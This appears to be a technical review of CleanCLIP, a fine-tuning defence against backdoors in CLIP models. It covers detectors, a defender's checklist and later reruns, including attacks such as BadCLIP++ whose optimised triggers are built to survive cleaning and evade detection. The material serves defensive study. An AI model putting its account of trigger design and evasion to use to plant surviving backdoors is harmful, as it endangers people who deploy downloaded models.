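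Even when training goes smoothly, it is best to fix the length of the run in advance, because the cosine schedule depends on the planned number of updates. A checkpoint from epoch 5 of a 10-epoch run differs from the result of a 5-epoch run because the learning rate is still about half its peak, rather than almost zero.

### Clean accuracy and what it misses

Clean accuracy is the easiest check. The defender should measure it with the same images and captions before and after cleaning, because the captions' wording affects the result. Verma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 captions per class, such as "a blurry photo of a banana" and "a tattoo of a banana". The defender should also measure accuracy on the model's intended task, since training on CC3M could damage abilities that ImageNet doesn't test.

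Checking clean accuracy can show that the fine-tuning was too aggressive, but not that it was strong enough to remove the backdoor. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning also kept clean accuracy near its original level, yet it left the BadNet attack success rate (ASR) at 99.8%.

### Planting a trigger of your own

Pasting a noise patch on some test images and checking whether the cleaned model labels them "banana" is an almost worthless test. A model responds to a trigger because it learned that trigger, and the defender's patch will probably differ from the attacker's. A model with some other backdoor could therefore pass as easily as a clean one.

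A more useful test is to plant a second backdoor, with a known trigger and target class, in a copy of the suspect model. The defender then cleans the copy with the intended settings and measures the attack success rate (ASR) of the planted trigger. The defender can plant the backdoor by poisoned fine-tuning, as Bansal and colleagues did with OpenAI's public model for 5 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The measured ASR can then guide the choice of learning rate, unimodal weight and number of epochs for cleaning. The final cleaning should start from the original suspect model, not the copy.

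If the planted backdoor survives, the settings are probably too weak. If it disappears, the hidden backdoor may still be there. *BadCLIP++* ran the same CleanCLIP recipe against many triggers on the same public model, and the results differed enormously:

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet, a slight warp | 98.4% | 14.2% |
| BadNet, a noise patch | 97.0% | 17.1% |
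| Blended, faint noise over the image | 99.6% | 18.4% |
| SIG, a pattern of regular stripes | 89.5% | 30.9% |
| TrojVQA, a small icon or logo | 98.3% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP, a patch optimised against CLIP | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| *BadCLIP++*, an optimised QR-code pattern | 99.99% | 99.98% |

A defender who tested only the warp trigger would have seen the ASR fall to 14% and might have accepted the model, even though the same fine-tuning barely lowered the ASR for the last two triggers. Such differences are to be expected if CleanCLIP weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, because two triggers can depend on different weights.

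Which trigger is hardest to remove can depend on the cleaning data, so testing only one is not enough. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, BadNet survived cleaning with MSCOCO better than Blended did, but the order reversed with SBU. It is safer to plant several kinds of trigger, each in a separate copy of the model, and judge the fine-tuning settings by the worst result. Even then, the attacker may have used a different kind of trigger, or planted the backdoor in a way that makes it harder to remove than one added by brief fine-tuning.

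### Searching for the hidden trigger

Trigger-inversion detectors try to recover a trigger from the model itself. They start with an arbitrary pattern and adjust it until it changes the model's output on many images. A backdoor should make such a pattern unusually easy to find.

DECREE, a backdoor detector from 2023, searches for a pattern that gives many different images nearly the same embedding, and it doesn't need a list of classes. In a clean encoder the pattern usually has to be large, so a small one suggests a backdoor. *BadCLIP++* tested DECREE on poisoned CLIP models. DECREE detected 100% of those with a Blended backdoor and 80% of those with BadNet, but only 50% with WaNet, 40% with stripes and 10% with the paper's own trigger. It raised no false alarms on clean models, so an alarm is good reason for concern. Because it misses many backdoors, the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence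 that a model is clean.

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, describe a detector that searches one class at a time. For each candidate class $c$, it looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that makes unrelated images look like members of that class. Write $s_k(x)$ for the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the caption of class $k$. The detector maximises the average over the images of

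$$
s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x+\delta)
$$

and allows no pixel value to change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The expression is positive when class $c$ beats its strongest rival. The search needs access to the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes. With 500 images the recovered triggers worked slightly less well, and with 100 they worked much less well.

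CLIP-Inspector then tests each recovered pattern on new images. A class looks suspicious if its pattern has a high attack success rate (ASR) and was easy to find. It combines these two measures into one score per class, and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

The detector judged 47 of 50 models correctly, missing 2 of the 40 backdoored ones and raising a false alarm on 1 of the 10 clean ones. Jindal and colleagues report that it still found backdoors reliably when an attacker trained the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close copies, although the recovered patterns worked less well in that test.

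Most of this evidence, however, doesn't come from backdoors in CLIP's encoders, which are the kind CleanCLIP is meant to remove. The 50 models used prompt tuning, which leaves the encoders unchanged and trains a small added network to adjust the captions to each image. The backdoors were in that network. Jindal and colleagues tested poisoned image encoders only briefly, with a noise patch, a triangle and a piece of text as triggers. The detector classified all of these models correctly.

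The list of candidate classes is another weakness, because each search covered at most 50 classes and the true target was always among them. A real attacker can choose any caption, so a detector that searches only for "banana" and "dog" may miss a backdoor for "birthday cake". A longer list takes more time. Jindal and colleagues scanned 50 classes in under an hour on one A100 GPU, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes might take most of a day.

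A longer list also makes false alarms more likely at the same threshold. If a clean model's scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50 would pass the threshold of two about two thirds of the time, and the highest of 1,000 almost always would. Real scores evidently pass it less often, since only one clean model in ten set off an alarm. Still, the threshold is hard to trust for a much longer list. Jindal and colleagues suggest setting it with a few models already known to be clean or backdoored, and keeping the number of classes the same.

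Neither *BadCLIP++* nor Jindal and colleagues tested these detectors on models that CleanCLIP had already treated. A backdoor that still works on 17% of images may be too weak to detect but still useful to an attacker. Running a detector before cleaning as well as after is therefore worthwhile. If the first run identifies a target class, the defender knows which class to examine after cleaning. The second run should search for the trigger from scratch, because the pattern recovered in the first run may stop working even if the attacker's own trigger still works.

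### Checklist

- Find out whether the model's pretraining included a unimodal loss. If it did, or if nobody can tell, do not rely on CleanCLIP alone.
- Collect at least 100,000 clean pairs from a source that the attacker is unlikely to have reached, and screen them for mismatched captions.
- Before cleaning, record the clean accuracy on ImageNet and on the intended task, and run a trigger-inversion detector.
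- Start with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for a small model or $10^{-6}$ for a strong public one.
- Try the settings on copies with several different planted triggers, and adjust them according to the worst result.
- Clean the original suspect model for a fixed number of epochs. Save every epoch and log the two losses separately.
- Repeat the accuracy tests and the trigger search on the cleaned model.
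- Report the remaining ASR for each planted trigger, and do not describe the model as free of backdoors.

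## What the original experiments measured

Bansal and colleagues published CleanCLIP in October 2023 at ICCV, a large computer-vision conference. They knew of no earlier defence against backdoors in models like CLIP, so for comparison they adapted one from work on ordinary classifiers.

The main experiment used four CLIP models trained from scratch on CC3M, one for each standard attack. Every model had a ResNet-50 image encoder and 1,500 poisoned pairs in its training data, with "banana" as the target class. The models were then fine-tuned using CleanCLIP's default settings and tested on the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

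| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% | 10.46% | 19.06% | 18.10% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 9.8% | 18.33% | 18.14% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 0.1% | 18.83% | 18.69% |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% | 11.08% | 19.33% | 18.99% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in every case, so the repair cost these models very little.

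A model that guessed at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would label 0.1% of images "banana". After fine-tuning, WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) was at that level, so its backdoor was gone for practical purposes. The ASRs of the other three attacks were about a hundred times higher, at roughly 10%. An attacker who tried the trigger on ten different photographs would still expect about one success, which may be enough to get a banned picture past a filter.

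### Each loss on its own

Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned the four poisoned models with only one of the two losses.

| Attack | ASR, multimodal loss only | Clean accuracy | ASR, unimodal loss only | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.8% | 18.49% | 0.9% | 13.05% |
| Blended | 99.0% | 17.83% | 0.5% | 11.09% |
| WaNet | 98.0% | 17.87% | 0.02% | 12.79% |
| Label-consistent | 70.12% | 18.43% | 0.9% | 13.43% |

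Plain fine-tuning, which uses only the multimodal loss, hardly weakened three of the four backdoors. It did a little better against the label-consistent attack, which was the weakest to begin with. More training on clean pairs is therefore not enough to remove the backdoors at this learning rate. Bansal and colleagues' slides also show that plain fine-tuning left the embeddings of triggered images almost as far from those of the original images as before.

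The unimodal loss alone nearly eliminated all four backdoors, but the models lost between 30% and 40% of their clean accuracy. The same damage may explain part of the fall in ASR. Without the multimodal loss, a triggered image can drift away from the banana caption just as a photograph of a dog drifts away from the dog caption, a possibility that Bansal and colleagues mention. Such damage should not reduce ASR so much more than clean accuracy, though. The comparison is not quite fair, because the triggered images sit close together and one shift could move most of them away from "banana" at once. But it would be odd for that to happen by accident in all four models.

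Only the sum of the two losses gave both a low ASR and normal accuracy. Adding the multimodal loss to the unimodal loss restored five to seven points of accuracy, but it also raised the ASR from below 1% to about 10% for every attack except WaNet. Verma and colleagues later tried many learning rates and confirmed that neither loss alone can clean a model without a large drop in accuracy.

### Fewer poisoned pairs

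A real attacker might manage to plant far fewer than 1,500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues trained CC3M models with 75, 300 and 1,500 BadNet pairs and cleaned each with a unimodal weight of 8.

| Poisoned pairs | ASR before | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 95.26% | 2.38% |
| 300 | 98.1% | 3.66% |
| 1,500 | 99.94% | 7.7% |

Before cleaning, the three models have almost the same ASR, close to the maximum. After cleaning, the model trained on the most poisoned pairs has about three times the ASR of the model trained on the fewest. The extra poisoned pairs seem to have made the backdoor harder to remove, even though they barely raised the ASR before cleaning. A poisoned model's ASR is therefore a poor predictor of how well CleanCLIP will work on it.

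The difference between 2.38% and 3.66% is too small to interpret from single runs. The rise to 7.7% is more believable because the ASR after cleaning was also high, at 24.66%, in a related experiment with 1,500 poisoned pairs among only 500,000. The 10.46% in the main table comes from a unimodal weight of 1.

### OpenAI's public model

A model with 19% accuracy has little practical use, so Bansal and colleagues also tested CleanCLIP on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model. They planted a BadNet backdoor in the model by fine-tuning it, then ran CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs.

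| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 59.6% | 0% |
| After poisoning | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| After CleanCLIP | 57% | 17% |

CleanCLIP removed most of the backdoor here too, but the model still classified about one in six triggered images as a banana. That is worse than the 10.46% for the small BadNet model, despite the larger clean set. The learning rate was ten times lower, which probably explains some of the difference. The lower rate also protected accuracy, so a defender with a strong model may have to choose between preserving accuracy and removing more of the backdoor.

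The drop from 94.6% to 17% shows that the whole procedure worked on this model. But the experiment has no run with the multimodal loss alone, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the unimodal loss. The attacker's fine-tuning was short and gentle, and a backdoor planted that way might also fade under plain fine-tuning.

### A linear classifier on the image encoder

Many people who download CLIP discard the text encoder, keep the image encoder fixed, and train a linear classifier on its output. This method is known as a linear probe. The classifier scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the encoder's output values. Training it requires labelled images but no captions.

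Bansal and colleagues trained such a classifier on clean ImageNet images, using the image encoder from the BadNet model. It assigned 89.81% of triggered images to "banana". Its training data contained no triggers or attacker's captions, so the link between the trigger and "banana" must already have been in the image encoder's output. Discarding the text encoder therefore doesn't protect against the backdoor, even if the new classifier is trained on trustworthy data.

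With the encoder from the cleaned model, the ASR was 3.73%, and accuracy stayed at 40%. This is evidence that CleanCLIP changes how the image encoder processes triggered images. If it had only moved the embeddings of banana captions away from those of triggered images, the linear classifier would have been as vulnerable as before. Bansal and colleagues say they saw similar behaviour with other attacks, but give figures only for BadNet.

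### Supervised fine-tuning

A defender with labelled images can also train the image encoder to predict the labels. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 clean ImageNet images, 50 per class, for 10 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The attack success rate fell to 0% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet, and to 0.17% for the label-consistent attack. It was at most 0.15% for the BadNet models trained on fewer poisoned pairs.

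These ASRs are lower than CleanCLIP's, and accuracy rose to about 41%. That accuracy isn't comparable with the original models' 19%, because those models classified ImageNet without any labelled examples. The linear classifier on the frozen encoder, which also learned from ImageNet labels, had an accuracy close to 41%.

The linear probe result also helps explain why supervised fine-tuning works. Both methods train on clean labelled images, but the backdoor disappeared only under fine-tuning, which also updates the encoder.

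Smaller labelled sets show how drastic the change to the encoder can be:

| Labelled images | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.7% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 21.85% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 41.01% | about 0% |

Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 images removed the backdoor, but accuracy was lower than the poisoned model had achieved with no labels. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder lost much of what it had learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The learning rate, ten times CleanCLIP's default, may have contributed. They did not test supervised fine-tuning at the lower rate, so it is unclear whether the labels or the higher learning rate contributed more to removing the backdoor.

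The main drawback of supervised fine-tuning is that it produces an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of classes. CLIP can compare an image with any caption the user writes, but supervised fine-tuning does nothing to preserve this ability, since it changes the image encoder without reference to the text encoder. This is acceptable for someone who only needs to sort images into known categories and has enough labels, but not for image search or other uses that depend on free text.

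### Defences during pretraining

CleanCLIP repairs a model that has already been trained. Bansal and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent the backdoor from forming during training on poisoned data.

One experiment used CleanCLIP's combined loss from the start of pretraining. This worked only against the label-consistent attack, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.01%. BadNet, Blended and WaNet still had high ASRs. A possible reason is that the label-consistent attack uses true captions, so an encoder that is good at recognising visible content can match them to images without relying much on the patch. In the other attacks the captions are false, and the trigger is the only thing in the image that predicts them.

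CleanCLIP's results depend on using both the unimodal loss and clean data. The unimodal loss had little effect while the poisoned pairs were still in the training data. In the main experiment, clean data also had little effect without the unimodal loss.

The other defence was a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method for ordinary classifiers. ABL looks for suspicious training examples and then trains the model to unlearn them. To find them, Bansal and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to flag the 10,000 worst-matched pairs. They then trained a new model with the loss

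$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ABL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(u_i\cdot v_i)^2
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ covers only the pairs that were not flagged, the sum runs over the $K = 10{,}000$ flagged pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the unlearning. The added term is smallest when each flagged image is perpendicular to its caption, which means that the model sees no relation between them.

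It made almost no difference to the attack success rate, which was 99.89% for BadNet, 99.41% for Blended and 99.74% for WaNet. For the label-consistent attack it was 88.2%, slightly higher than with no defence.

The filter caught two thirds of the BadNet pairs but left about 530 in the data. In the poison-count experiment, 75 such pairs were enough for an ASR of 95%, so the filter was nearly useless as a defense.

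Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the detection by using the poisoned model. During pretraining, the similarity between image and caption rises much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones, presumably because the trigger is easy to learn. They therefore flagged the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity after 8 epochs, in models trained on 1.5 million pairs with 1,000 poisoned ones. This caught only 368 of the Blended pairs and 168 of the WaNet pairs, and the ASRs stayed at 98.53% and 99.35%. Giving the unlearning term more weight did not help. They also could not find a single epoch that worked well for detection across models with different amounts of poisoned data.

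The original ABL flags examples with the lowest training loss, and Huang and colleagues tested that rule on CLIP in 2025. They measured how often it ranked a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one, where random guessing would score 50%. With a ResNet-50, the scores ranged from 28% to 64%, depending on the attack. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss on a pair in contrastive training also depends on the other pairs in the batch, which makes it a noisy signal. Their own outlier detector worked far better, and filtering with it before retraining was effective. ABL's poor results therefore reflect poor detection and aren't evidence against filtering in general.

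### Figures that disagree

The paper contains several small inconsistencies:

- The ASR for Blended after CleanCLIP is 9.8% in the main results but 7.2% in the experiment on clean-set size. This is not just a misprint in one cell, because the average in the second table, 7.21%, is correct only with the lower figure.
- The text gives 99.26% as the ASR of the model with 1,500 BadNet pairs, where the tables have 99.94%.
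- The text gives the average ASR before cleaning as 95.93%. The table has 95.53%, which matches the four individual values.
- The text describes all four backdoors as having an ASR of about 99.9%, but the label-consistent attack had 83.58%.

None of these affects the main finding, since the gap between about 99% and about 10% is far larger than any of them.

### Limits of the design

Every experiment used "banana" as the target class. Backdoors with other targets might be easier or harder to remove, for example if the target is a concept that appears in thousands of clean captions. Bansal and colleagues also report a single run per setting, so the tables do not show how much the ASR would vary with the random seed.

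All the models had a ResNet-50 image encoder, and all but one had a clean accuracy of about 19% or less before cleaning. Such weak models have learned only a rough match between images and captions, and may be easier to change without visible harm than a strong one. The single test on a strong model used one trigger and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 17%, higher than for any attack in the main experiment. As Verma and colleagues point out, the cleaned models were also all pretrained with the multimodal loss alone. Bansal and colleagues trained models with both the multimodal and unimodal losses, but did not try to clean them.

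Three of the four triggers are random noise, either in a patch or over the whole image, and the fourth is a warp. None is a structured trigger, meaning one made of regular shapes such as stripes, triangles or text.

The experiments also tested only for backdoors that Bansal and colleagues had planted, not for accidental ones such as the birthday-cake backdoor that CC3M can cause.

Finally, none of the attacks was designed to survive CleanCLIP. BadNet and Blended date from 2017, and an attacker today can read the CleanCLIP paper, run the published procedure and adjust the trigger until it survives. Bansal and colleagues wrote that their work could inspire attacks that remain potent under CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP barely weakened the two optimised triggers in the *BadCLIP++* comparison, so the original results can be far from the worst case.

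## What later reruns found

Several groups have since run CleanCLIP on models they had poisoned themselves. Most were versions of OpenAI's public CLIP, on which Bansal and colleagues had run only one test. CleanCLIP again removed most of the effect of simple triggers, but it usually reduced accuracy more than it had in the 2023 tests. It was much less reliable against attacks designed to survive fine-tuning.

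### Models trained from scratch

Verma and colleagues came closest to repeating the main 2023 experiment. They counted cleaning as successful only if it cut the ASR to 5% or less without a significant loss of clean accuracy. Most of the 2023 results would fail this test, since three of the four triggers still worked about 10% of the time.

CleanCLIP worked on a ResNet-50 model trained on six million pairs with the multimodal loss alone. The model's clean accuracy was 23.76% before cleaning and 24.04% after. This confirms the 2023 result with twice as much pretraining data. The lower attack success rate is partly due to the search over learning rates, because Verma and colleagues used that rate to pick the best run.

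A model pretrained on six million pairs with both the multimodal and unimodal losses was much harder to clean. Reducing its attack success rate to 5% cut its clean accuracy from 23.86% to 13.05%, a relative loss of 45%. The two models' accuracies were only 0.1 points apart before cleaning, so better classification does not explain why the second was harder to clean. The unimodal loss in its pretraining is the more likely cause.

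Verma and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a deep-clustering loss to the cleaning, since a model already trained with the unimodal loss may have little left to learn from more training with that loss. Deep clustering sorts images into groups by their embeddings and then trains the encoder to predict each image's group. Adding it did not fix the problem either.

Cleaning sometimes reduced accuracy even in models that had only ever trained with the multimodal loss. OpenAI's public model, poisoned by fine-tuning with that loss, lost 17% of its accuracy, or about ten points from a starting point near 60%, when cleaning brought its ASR down to 5%. When the poisoning used both losses, the model lost 33% of its accuracy. For models with a vision transformer as the image encoder, the corresponding drops were 30% and 41%. The reruns therefore clearly confirm the original result only for ResNet-50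 models trained from scratch with the multimodal loss alone.

### Standard triggers on OpenAI's models

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, tested CleanCLIP on two of OpenAI's models, the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer that cuts each image into 32-by-32-pixel squares). They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning for five epochs on about 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target class. They then cleaned the models with 250,000 other CC3M pairs.

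| Encoder | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BadNet | 99.2% | 14.5% | 57.5% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended | 99.4% | 19.5% | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50 | WaNet | 99.2% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 52.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 89.9% | 6.4% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 50.9% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 55.0% |

These results broadly confirm the 2023 paper. CleanCLIP again removed the WaNet backdoor, and it greatly weakened the two noise-trigger backdoors but did not remove them from the ResNet-50. The Blended result on ViT-B/32 is weaker evidence than it looks, because that backdoor worked on only half of the images before fine-tuning.

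Four groups have cleaned a BadNet backdoor from OpenAI's ResNet-50, which makes this the best-replicated test of CleanCLIP. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a plain yellow square as the patch instead of random noise.

| Experiment | Clean pairs | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 250,000 | 94.6% | 17% | 1.4 points |
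| *BadCLIP++* | 100,000 | 97.0% | 17.1% | 5.0 points |
| Singh and colleagues | 250,000 | 99.2% | 14.5% | 4.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 500,000 | 99.5% | 22.0% | 6.2 points |

The remaining ASR is very similar in all four, even though the largest clean set was five times as large as the smallest. For a strong ResNet-50 with a patch trigger, a defender should expect the attack to still succeed on roughly one triggered image in six, and more CC3M pairs may not change that rate much.

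The accuracy figures are less consistent. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate as *BadCLIP++*, and their model lost even more accuracy. This is another reason to start with Bansal and colleagues' lower rate when fine-tuning a strong model.

Results for the Blended attack on the same encoder were less consistent. Its ASR after CleanCLIP was 18.4% in *BadCLIP++* and 19.5% in Singh and colleagues' test, but only 0.1% in Wang and colleagues' test.

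### How much the unimodal loss adds

In Bansal and colleagues' 2023 experiments, plain fine-tuning left the BadNet, Blended and WaNet backdoors almost intact, so nearly all of CleanCLIP's improvement came from the unimodal loss. They did not report plain fine-tuning results for OpenAI's model, but Wang and colleagues later did, for six attacks and two encoders.

Four of the attacks planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. These were BadNet, Blended, SIG (regular stripes over the whole image) and BadCLIP (an optimised patch). The other two attacks used a smaller image collection called VOC. BadEncoder trains the image encoder directly to respond to a white square in the corner, and BadVision does the same with a faint optimised pattern over the whole image.

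For cleaning, Wang and colleagues used 500,000 clean CC3M pairs for ten epochs, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of $4.5\times10^{-6}$. This gives about 78,000 updates, five times as many as the default run. CleanCLIP took just over three and a half hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Encoder | Attack | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, CleanCLIP | Accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Accuracy, CleanCLIP |
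|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 99.92% | 44.09% | 31.46% | 56.42% | 54.91% |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 99.86% | 75.71% | 0.12% | 56.73% | 54.94% |
| ViT-B/32 | SIG | 99.55% | 22.81% | 7.96% | 56.45% | 55.24% |
| ViT-B/32 | BadEncoder | 99.38% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 56.40% | 55.32% |
| ViT-B/32 | BadCLIP | 99.94% | 89.61% | 77.48% | 56.99% | 54.78% |
| ViT-B/32 | BadVision | 99.56% | 38.14% | 18.35% | 56.43% | 54.96% |
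| ResNet-50 | BadNet | 99.47% | 35.55% | 21.95% | 54.78% | 52.74% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended | 99.20% | 0.19% | 0.10% | 54.56% | 52.61% |
| ResNet-50 | SIG | 98.22% | 5.67% | 1.18% | 54.73% | 52.36% |
| ResNet-50 | BadEncoder | 98.01% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 54.81% | 52.34% |
| ResNet-50 | BadCLIP | 99.38% | 89.68% | 19.97% | 56.99% | 52.38% |
| ResNet-50 | BadVision | 84.71% | 11.49% | 28.74% | 54.72% | 52.81% |

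Plain fine-tuning worked far better here than in 2023. It brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 50% in nine of the twelve cases and removed the backdoor almost completely in three of those. Adding the unimodal loss still helped in eleven cases and roughly halved the average ASR on both encoders, from 45% to 23% on ViT-B/32 and from 24% to 12% on the ResNet-50. These results support the 2023 finding that the unimodal loss helps, but it accounts for a much smaller part of the repair on these models.

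The benefit also varies widely between triggers. With Blended on ViT-B/32, adding the unimodal loss took the backdoor from usually working to almost never working. With BadNet on the same encoder, it lowered the ASR by only 13 points. With BadVision on the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left a higher ASR than plain fine-tuning.

The BadCLIP row for the ResNet-50 may contain a copying error. Its accuracy after plain fine-tuning is 56.99%, identical to the ViT-B/32 figure and about two points above every other ResNet-50 figure in that column. The two models' ASRs are also nearly identical. If the figures were miscopied, the large apparent gain from the unimodal loss in that row means little. Without the row, the average gain on the ResNet-50 would almost disappear, at about 11% against 10%.

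CleanCLIP had a lower clean accuracy than plain fine-tuning in every row. Apart from the doubtful one, the gap was between 1.1 and 2.5 points. The models started at about 60% on ViT-B/32 and 59% on the ResNet-50 in most cases, so plain fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss and the unimodal loss adds to it. (BadVision is an exception on the ResNet-50. The attack itself had lowered accuracy to 51.16%, and both kinds of cleaning raised it again.)

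### Searching for captions instead of classifying

CLIP is also widely used for retrieval, where the model ranks a large collection of captions by how well they match an image. Singh and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images from MSCOCO. They counted the attack as successful if the target appeared among the five top-ranked captions.

| Encoder | Trigger | ASR after CleanCLIP, ImageNet classification | ASR after CleanCLIP, COCO retrieval |
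|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BadNet | 14.5% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended | 19.5% | 44.3% |
| ResNet-50 | WaNet | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The ASR was higher in retrieval than in classification for every model, partly because retrieval only requires the target to appear in the top five results, while classification requires it to come first. A weakened backdoor may no longer rank the banana caption first but still keep it near the top. The retrieval figure is more relevant for an image search engine that shows several results, and 44.3% is too high to call the repair successful.

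Wang and colleagues also measured retrieval, on ViT-B/32 only, and the pattern differed from classification. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 1.32% for BadNet, 0.52% for Blended, 1.48% for SIG and 0.34% for BadEncoder, but 35.16% for BadVision and 99.32% for BadCLIP, which was almost unchanged. BadNet's ASR was far below the 31.46% in classification, but that backdoor was already much weaker in retrieval before cleaning, at 53.38%.

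In their retrieval tests, CleanCLIP's clean accuracy was between 0.7 and 1.9 points higher than that of plain fine-tuning for all six attacks, whereas its ImageNet accuracy was lower. The unimodal loss's effect on clean accuracy may therefore depend on the task, so a defender who mainly needs retrieval should measure accuracy on retrieval.

### Cleaning with 20,000 ImageNet images

Wang and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/32 experiment with a much smaller clean set of 20,000 ImageNet images, 20 from each class. Because ImageNet has labels but no captions, they turned each label into a caption of the form "a photo of a banana" for their own method, and presumably used the same captions for CleanCLIP.

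| Attack | CleanCLIP, 500,000 CC3M pairs | Plain fine-tuning, 20,000 ImageNet images | CleanCLIP, 20,000 ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 31.46% | 99.73% | 99.79% |
| Blended | 0.12% | 90.11% | 33.40% |
| SIG | 7.96% | 93.22% | 90.95% |
| BadEncoder | 0.04% | 5.01% | 1.01% |
| BadCLIP | 77.48% | 99.91% | 99.92% |
| BadVision | 18.35% | 82.89% | 80.79% |

With this clean set, CleanCLIP had no effect on BadNet, a simple trigger. It clearly helped only against Blended. It also nearly removed BadEncoder, but so did plain fine-tuning.

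The rerun changed several things at once, so the smaller number of images may not be the only cause of the poor result. If Wang and colleagues kept the other settings, ten epochs on 20,000 images would be only about 3,100 updates, against 78,000 in the main experiment. The captions were also much less varied, with only 1,000 different ones. A random batch of 64 would contain about two pairs of images with identical captions, and the multimodal loss would still treat each image as a mismatch for the other's caption.

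In a roughly comparable 2023 experiment, CleanCLIP lowered the BadNet ASR of a small model to 53% using 10,000 CC3M pairs. That run had about half as many updates at about twice the learning rate, so the total amount of training was similar. The much worse result here probably has to do with the stronger model, the ImageNet captions or both. Either way, a small labelled image collection is a poor substitute for a large set of real captions when running CleanCLIP.

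### Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning

The attacks in the 2023 paper used triggers that the attacker had picked, but later attackers optimised theirs. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to build a backdoor that would resist both detection and fine-tuning. They adjust a small patch until images containing it are already close to the target class's captions and pictures. The poisoned training then has to change the model less, and it also keeps the weights close to their original values.

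BadVision (2025) spreads its trigger over the whole image as a faint pattern. The attacker optimises the pattern to move an image's embedding towards a chosen target, and trains the encoder to distinguish the real trigger from other optimised noise.

*BadCLIP++*, by some of the same researchers as BadCLIP, extends that attack. The trigger looks like a QR code, and the attacker inserts the target phrase into the original caption instead of replacing it. During poisoning, extra losses pull triggered images into a tight cluster and steer the model towards weights where small changes have little effect on the backdoor. The strongest form of the attack requires control over training, so it suits someone who publishes a poisoned model for others to download.

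Three groups have measured CleanCLIP against BadCLIP, with very different results:

| Experiment | Encoder | Clean pairs | ASR before | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadCLIP++* | ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 250,000 | 98.8% | 40.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 500,000 | 99.4% | 20.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 250,000 | 95.0% | 19.6% |
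| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 500,000 | 99.9% | 77.5% |

On the ResNet-50, the attack success rate falls steadily as the clean set grows. Singh and colleagues used the poisoned model from the BadCLIP paper, so a badly executed attack is unlikely to explain their lower figure. This suggests that BadCLIP resists a short cleaning much better than a long one.

The ViT-B/32 results show the opposite, with a far higher attack success rate when twice as many clean pairs were used. But the attacks were not identical, as Wang and colleagues used "mushroom" as the target class and their backdoor was somewhat stronger before cleaning. BadCLIP is clearly harder to remove than BadNet in most of these tests, but no single number describes how well it survives cleaning.

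CleanCLIP did better against BadVision with 500,000 pairs, leaving an ASR of 18.35% on ViT-B/32 and 28.74% on the ResNet-50. It was ineffective against *BadCLIP++*, whose ASR fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The attack's designers reported that result, and neither Singh and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the attack. The BadCLIP results varied a lot with the clean set, so a longer cleaning run by another group would be informative.

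### Triggers in the text

An attacker can also hide the trigger in text, so that a certain word or sentence makes the model match a query with the wrong images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tested CleanCLIP against such attacks, using the 2023 recipe of ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs. After cleaning on CC3M, the paper's own backdoor still succeeded 86.63% of the time, and an older baseline attack 56.29%.

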